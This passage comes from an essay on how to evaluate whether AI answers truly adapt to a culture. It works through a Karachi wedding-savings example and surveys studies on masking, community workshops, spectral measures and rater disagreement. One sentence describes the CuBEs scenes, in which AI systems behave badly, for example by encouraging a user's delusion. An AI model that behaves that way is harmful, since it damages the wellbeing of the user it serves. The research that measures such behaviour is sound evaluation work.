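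To swap markers, an evaluator would take an answer written for one community, replace its names, places, dishes and currency with those of another, and ask people from the second community whether it still makes sense. The result depends on which two communities the evaluator picks. Many people in Mexico City save through rotating groups called *tandas*, so much of the structural answer for Karachi would still work there. The test would then make the answer look superficial, even though its advice depends on how people in both cities save. Using several communities would reduce this problem.

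A clumsy swap can cause the opposite error, making the original problem seem more tied to its culture than it was. A script replaced boxes of chocolate bars with 64 servings of spinach stew and made a maths problem absurd, but that doesn't mean the original problem was deeply American.

Both tests also go wrong when the right answer is the same everywhere. Suppose the parent only asks how long it takes to save Rs 600,000 at Rs 20,000 a month without interest. The answer is 30 months in any city, so masking leaves no difference and swapping introduces no error. An evaluator who treated that as token adaptation would penalise a correct answer. Conversely, a stereotyped answer could pass both tests. For example, an answer that offers every Pakistani only Islamic accounts differs in substance from the one for Cleveland.

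### Comparing many answers

Comparing answers within one community can show whether a model relies on a stereotype. Researchers could ask about families in Karachi who differ in ethnicity (Pashtun or Punjabi), type of income (salaried or paid by the day) and the age of their daughter (six or twenty). A model that relies on a stereotype of Pakistan would suggest the same savings committee and Islamic bank account to every family, while a model that adapts to each family would change the costs, timetable and financial products.

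Researchers can also send the same request many times and measure repetition in the answers with entropy, as Suchdev and Lovato did for maths problems. However, superficial variety can produce a good score, since a program that drew names from a civil register would score well even if it gave every family the same plan. Repetition can also be right, for example when 50 answers all include the useful question of who pays for the furniture.

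*Repertoires, Not Scores* proposes comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers in the same situation, which helps to show how much the model's answers should vary. If parents in Karachi recommend committees more often to salaried families than to families with irregular incomes, a model's advice should show a similar pattern. This comparison would measure what people usually recommend, which may not be what works.

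### Asking people from the community

Community members notice problems that a program would miss. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) studies how they notice them. The term "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a thin description of a wink covers only the closing eyelid, while a thick one includes what the wink meant.

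The 37 participants, from Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, wrote prompts about their own cultures. They commented individually on the images that an AI system produced, then discussed them in workshops lasting about four hours. Qadri and colleagues sorted their judgements into five dimensions:

- *Incorrectness*: a physical thing looks wrong, such as Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
- *Missingness*: something expected is absent, such as beaches in pictures of an island.
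- *Specificity*: a detail belongs to another group, such as Arab styles of dress in a picture of Pakistan.
- *Coherence*: the parts don't belong together, such as people boating at a Sikh temple.
- *Connotation*: the picture suggests something unwelcome, as when every Pakistani man has a beard.

Coherence is closest to structural adaptation, because each item in a picture can be accurate while the scene is wrong. One Pakistani participant objected to a picture of women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, because women go there to protest and these women looked as if they had come for a picnic. Participants often struggled to explain such judgements and used phrases like "there's a vibe", so a researcher could not easily have written the judgements into a scoring guide beforehand.

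But members of a community don't always want more depth. One Sri Lankan participant wanted more national symbols, including the national bird and the Naa tree. Banks had also noticed that communities want to see their own heroes in the curriculum.

The workshops covered only images, and Qadri and colleagues leave open how the method should change for text. *CURE* (2025) applies the idea to language models by placing social norms in realistic situations and scoring a model's reasoning as well as its accuracy. A fixed benchmark is easier to repeat, but it leaves out the discussion in which workshop participants explained themselves and sometimes changed their minds.

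*Toward Cultural Alignment* combined individual ratings with group discussion to evaluate illustrated stories about managing diabetes. Nineteen representatives of five African communities marked the words and parts of images that influenced them. In focus groups, they revisited the stories they had disagreed about and separated meaningful use of culture from decoration. How a cultural marker fitted its setting mattered more than whether it was present. Recurring faults included "forced insertion", omission and the violation of norms.

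The study's scoring scale partly worked against this finding. Its low end described stories with no recognisable cultural markers or relevance, so a plain story like the one about Elif's soup and bread might have scored badly. Evaluators who want to detect structural adaptation should ask about fit without mentioning markers.

Readers can also approve of bad advice. A parent in Karachi might like the surface answer because it is friendly and clear, without knowing that bank deposits there mostly lost value after inflation. Parents know best which costs they face, but they may not know which savings product will keep its value.

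### Measuring whether the answer helped

The most direct test is to give parents different answers at random and compare the results. Researchers could check after a week whether each parent has a budget that covers their family's actual costs, and after a year how much the family has saved.

A comparison of just the surface and structural answers would not show why one did better, because they differ in length, tone and financial detail as well as in culture. A stronger experiment would use four versions:

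| | Without local markers | With local markers |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard plan** | General advice | The same advice with local names and dishes |
| **Plan changed to fit the community** | Advice about savings groups and who pays, in plain words | The same advice with local names and dishes |

Comparing the rows would show what changing the plan adds, and comparing the columns would show what the markers add. The design could also detect whether markers make people more willing to read the advice, as Resnicow expected of surface changes.

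*Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026) used a quicker version of the task test to study whether AI helps non-native speakers use new English expressions. Participants wrote with AI support, and 144 native speakers then judged the writing for qualities such as appropriateness and ease of understanding. This design measures how well people wrote with the help, rather than how good the help looked. For the wedding, a financial adviser could similarly judge the budgets that parents draw up.

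Researchers would also need to report results separately for families with different customs, because a good average can hide harm to some of them.

### The tests on the two wedding answers

Nobody has run these tests on the two answers. The first two rows below come from reading the texts, and the fourth is a guess.

| Test | Surface answer | Structural answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the markers | Leaves a standard savings plan | Leaves a savings group, gold and the question of who pays |
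| Swap in markers from Cleveland | Still makes sense | Much of the advice stops making sense |
| Compare many answers | Cannot tell from one answer | Cannot tell from one answer |
| Ask parents in Karachi | Probably clear, but may miss their main costs | Probably closer to their choices, but less useful to those without a committee |
| Measure budgets or savings | Unknown | Unknown |

The structural answer passes the masking test only if evaluators leave words such as "committee", "gold" and "Islamic" unmasked. An automatically generated list of markers might include all three, and the answer would then fail for the same reason as the story about the power cut.

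### Coping with an unfamiliar culture

Researchers can apply these tests only to communities they have thought of, and cultures can be as small as one profession in one city. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) proposes testing how well a model handles a culture it does not know.

Saha and colleagues illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the people at one end by watching two pairs of friends exchange messages. Then a third pair arrives, with a shared past unknown to the octopus. The octopus could refuse to answer, which would leave the newcomers without service. It could answer in a style it already knew, which would give them something like the Cleveland savings plan in Karachi. It could also stop to learn at fixed intervals, much as developers retrain models on new cultural data, but newcomers might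 arrive at any time. Saha and colleagues prefer an octopus that notices the unfamiliar pattern, keeps the conversation going and learns quickly.

They call this ability meta-cultural competence and divide it into two parts. *Variational awareness* is a sense of how much an answer varies between cultures. *Explication and negotiation* means stating what the system assumes about the user's culture and finding out the rest with as little effort from the user as possible. The structural wedding answer does some of this because it includes a question about whether the parent has a preference about interest.

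Saha and colleagues suggest a measure only for variational awareness. About two thirds of countries drive on the right and one third on the left. If nobody has named a country, a model's uncertainty about the side of the road should be

−(⅔ log₂ ⅔ + ⅓ log₂ ⅓) ≈ 0.92 bits

Once the user mentions Kenya, it should fall to zero. The score, Δ, is the average fall:

Δ = average over countries of (entropy with no country named − entropy with the country named)

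A small demonstration tested Llama 3.1 8B on 25 questions about five countries. Naming India or the United States reduced the model's uncertainty on 48% of the questions, while naming Iran reduced it on only 24%. On average, naming a country made the model less certain for all but the United States. The measure doesn't account for accuracy, so a model that becomes confidently wrong about Kenya also scores well.

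### A map of 170 countries

The proposal led to a larger study from the same university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* tests whether a model can identify how countries resemble one another in nine domains, including food, religion, holidays and currency. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) explains the method.

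For each domain, the researchers ask a model the same question about each of 170 countries and record the probability it gives to every possible answer. They then compare the countries pair by pair, which produces a 170-by-170 table. The method is called "spectral" after the table's eigenvalues, numbers that summarise its main patterns.

Two measures describe the result. *Effective rank* estimates how many distinct patterns the table contains. By the usual definition, it would be 1 if all the countries had identical answers and 170 if no two had anything in common. The *spectral gap ratio* is high when countries' answers are alike and low when they are not. Together they give four possible structures:

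| Example | Distinct patterns | Similarity between countries | What this means |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Few | High | Much the same everywhere |
| Currency | Many | Low | Each country has its own |
| Food | Many | High | Shared staples, with clusters of similar countries |
| Religion | Few | Low | Separate blocks of countries |

The researchers had 80 people from 16 world regions rank the nine domains by how much answers should vary between countries, to provide a human standard. All eight models grouped food with currency, as if neighbouring countries shared no cuisine, and the researchers conclude that models learn national foods as separate, stereotyped labels. But people also ranked national dishes near the country-specific end, close to currency. A ranking of how much answers vary also doesn't show whether neighbouring countries resemble each other, so the evidence that the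 models are mistaken is weaker than it first appears.

The researchers then tested whether the spectral measure predicts useful behaviour. GPT-4o played users whose breakfast habits came from ten volunteers, and six models recommended recipes to them in 1,200 conversations. A judge scored how well each recipe fitted the user and how much the model had done to understand the user first. The spectral measure predicted these scores better than existing cultural tests. Llama models did well on both the measure and the recipes, while Gemma, which was strong on an older factual test, did worse on the recipes. With only six models, other differences between Llama and Gemma could explain this.

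Aya 8B gave better recommendations only when the researchers prompted it to ask about the user's background, which is some evidence that clarifying questions help.

Seven of the volunteers rated a sample of the conversations without knowing which model had produced them. Their rankings were similar to the judge's, but they found the recipes repetitive and shallow, often clichés or small variations on one dish. A model can therefore do well on the spectral measure and still write token recipes. The measure describes a model's knowledge of how countries compare. That knowledge is useful for adapting an answer, but the model may not use it. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

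### When members of a community disagree

Asking a community whether an answer fits is hardest when its members disagree. In Qadri and colleagues' Pakistani workshop, one participant said that women in a bazaar would not wear crop tops, "even though that is very me," and later defended pictures of women in traditional clothes as representing the culture and not a small minority. Another participant wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman from "a modern society".

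People can therefore judge an answer differently for their community and for themselves, so the wording of the question matters. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for adapting models to different countries' values, asked evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan to choose the answer "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. That wording suits a study of national values, but for wedding advice it would favour the majority custom, as benchmarks based on majority votes do. If evaluators were asked "Would this plan work for your family?", much of their disagreement would show whom the answer fits.

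Discussion can settle disagreements that come from missing knowledge. One Pakistani participant had never heard of Nauroz, a spring festival, being celebrated in Lahore or Karachi. Another described ten days of celebrations in Skardu, in the north, including contests where the person whose egg breaks loses. A reader from Karachi might well have marked a story about that contest as wrong. Discussion does less to settle differences in what people want, such as the participants' debate over whether AI should show their cities looking clean or with stray cats and electricity poles.

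Before averaging the ratings, researchers can check whether the community shares an answer. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, estimates this from how closely people's answers agree across many questions. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applied it to World Values Survey answers from ten countries and to answers from ten models. The models often exaggerated the consensus or failed to reproduce it. If a community contains several groups with different answers, an evaluator could report how well the advice fits each group.

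Another solution is for the community to negotiate a position first. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) did this with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. Members of each organisation worked with a designated lead to choose and describe 400 photographs that showed how they wanted to appear. The lead then rated AI-generated images, usually 300 of them, and the researchers trained a model to predict the ratings. The model's predictions matched the leads' ratings significantly better than standard image measures did.

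The organisation for people with vision impairments in Kenya wanted braille displays drawn correctly, but it also wanted pictures of blind students and workers, to counter the belief that educating blind people is pointless. That goal is close to Ladson-Billings's third criterion, and a test of accuracy alone would miss it. However, one person's ratings don't show any disagreement left after the negotiation, so the method works better for an organisation that can choose a representative than for a group such as all the parents of Karachi.

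### Who the raters are, and how many

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, measured how much raters' cultural background changes their verdicts. The ratings concerned harmful or offensive content, not cultural fit. Among 1,062 candidate records, they found only eight datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where they came from. They grouped countries into zones with similar values and modelled each rating as

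rating = baseline + cultural zone + age, gender and ethnicity + individual rater + item + error

The rater term accounts for people who are strict about everything, and the item term accounts for content that almost everyone finds offensive. Adding cultural zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, even after the researchers controlled for demographics. They estimate that, without adequate cultural representation, about 10% of items would pass as safe even though people from some cultures would find them unsafe.

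On average, however, cultural zone accounted for only about 5% of the differences between raters. Most disagreement was therefore between people from the same zone, so recruiting one person per country would not solve the problem. Age can also matter. *CulturalFrames* (2025) tested image generators in ten countries and found that raters aged 18 to 24 gave images an average score of 0.75 for matching their prompts, compared with 0.68 from raters over 45.

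The number of raters also affects the verdict. Suppose 60% of parents in Karachi would prefer the structural answer. A majority of five randomly chosen parents would still prefer the surface answer 32% of the time. With 25 parents, this would fall to about 15%. According to The Decoder, a Google study simulated thousands of combinations of budgets and rater numbers and found that the usual one to five raters per example are often too few for reproducible comparisons between models, and that fewer than ten is not enough.

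Small international panels give limited evidence of cultural differences. In *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026), five people in each of 12 countries judged whether AI systems had behaved badly in short scenes, for example by encouraging a user's delusion. Only one of 11 questions got the same majority label in every country, and four got opposite labels in different countries. With five raters per country, some of these differences could easily be chance. Raters also read scenes rewritten for their own country, so they were not all judging the same text.

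AI judges would be cheaper than human raters, but they are least reliable where people disagree. Ayad and colleagues found that AI judges matched the majority best in countries where the raters agreed. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, AI judges' scores correlated with people's at 0.82 to 0.89 for Luo stories, but no judge had a statistically significant correlation for AmaXhosa stories. Saakyan and colleagues found that models could not reliably replace raters from different cultures, but could help identify the items on which those raters would disagree. Developers could use the models to decide which answers need a larger human panel.

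These studies give less direct evidence about the effect of expertise, because they did not compare experts with other members of the same community. The right expertise also depends on the question. A Punjabi mother in Karachi knows what her relatives will expect her to buy, a Pashtun father knows a different set of obligations, and a local financial adviser knows how the value of deposits and gold has changed. Evaluators could ask the parents whether the plan fits and the adviser whether it is sound, and report the two answers separately.
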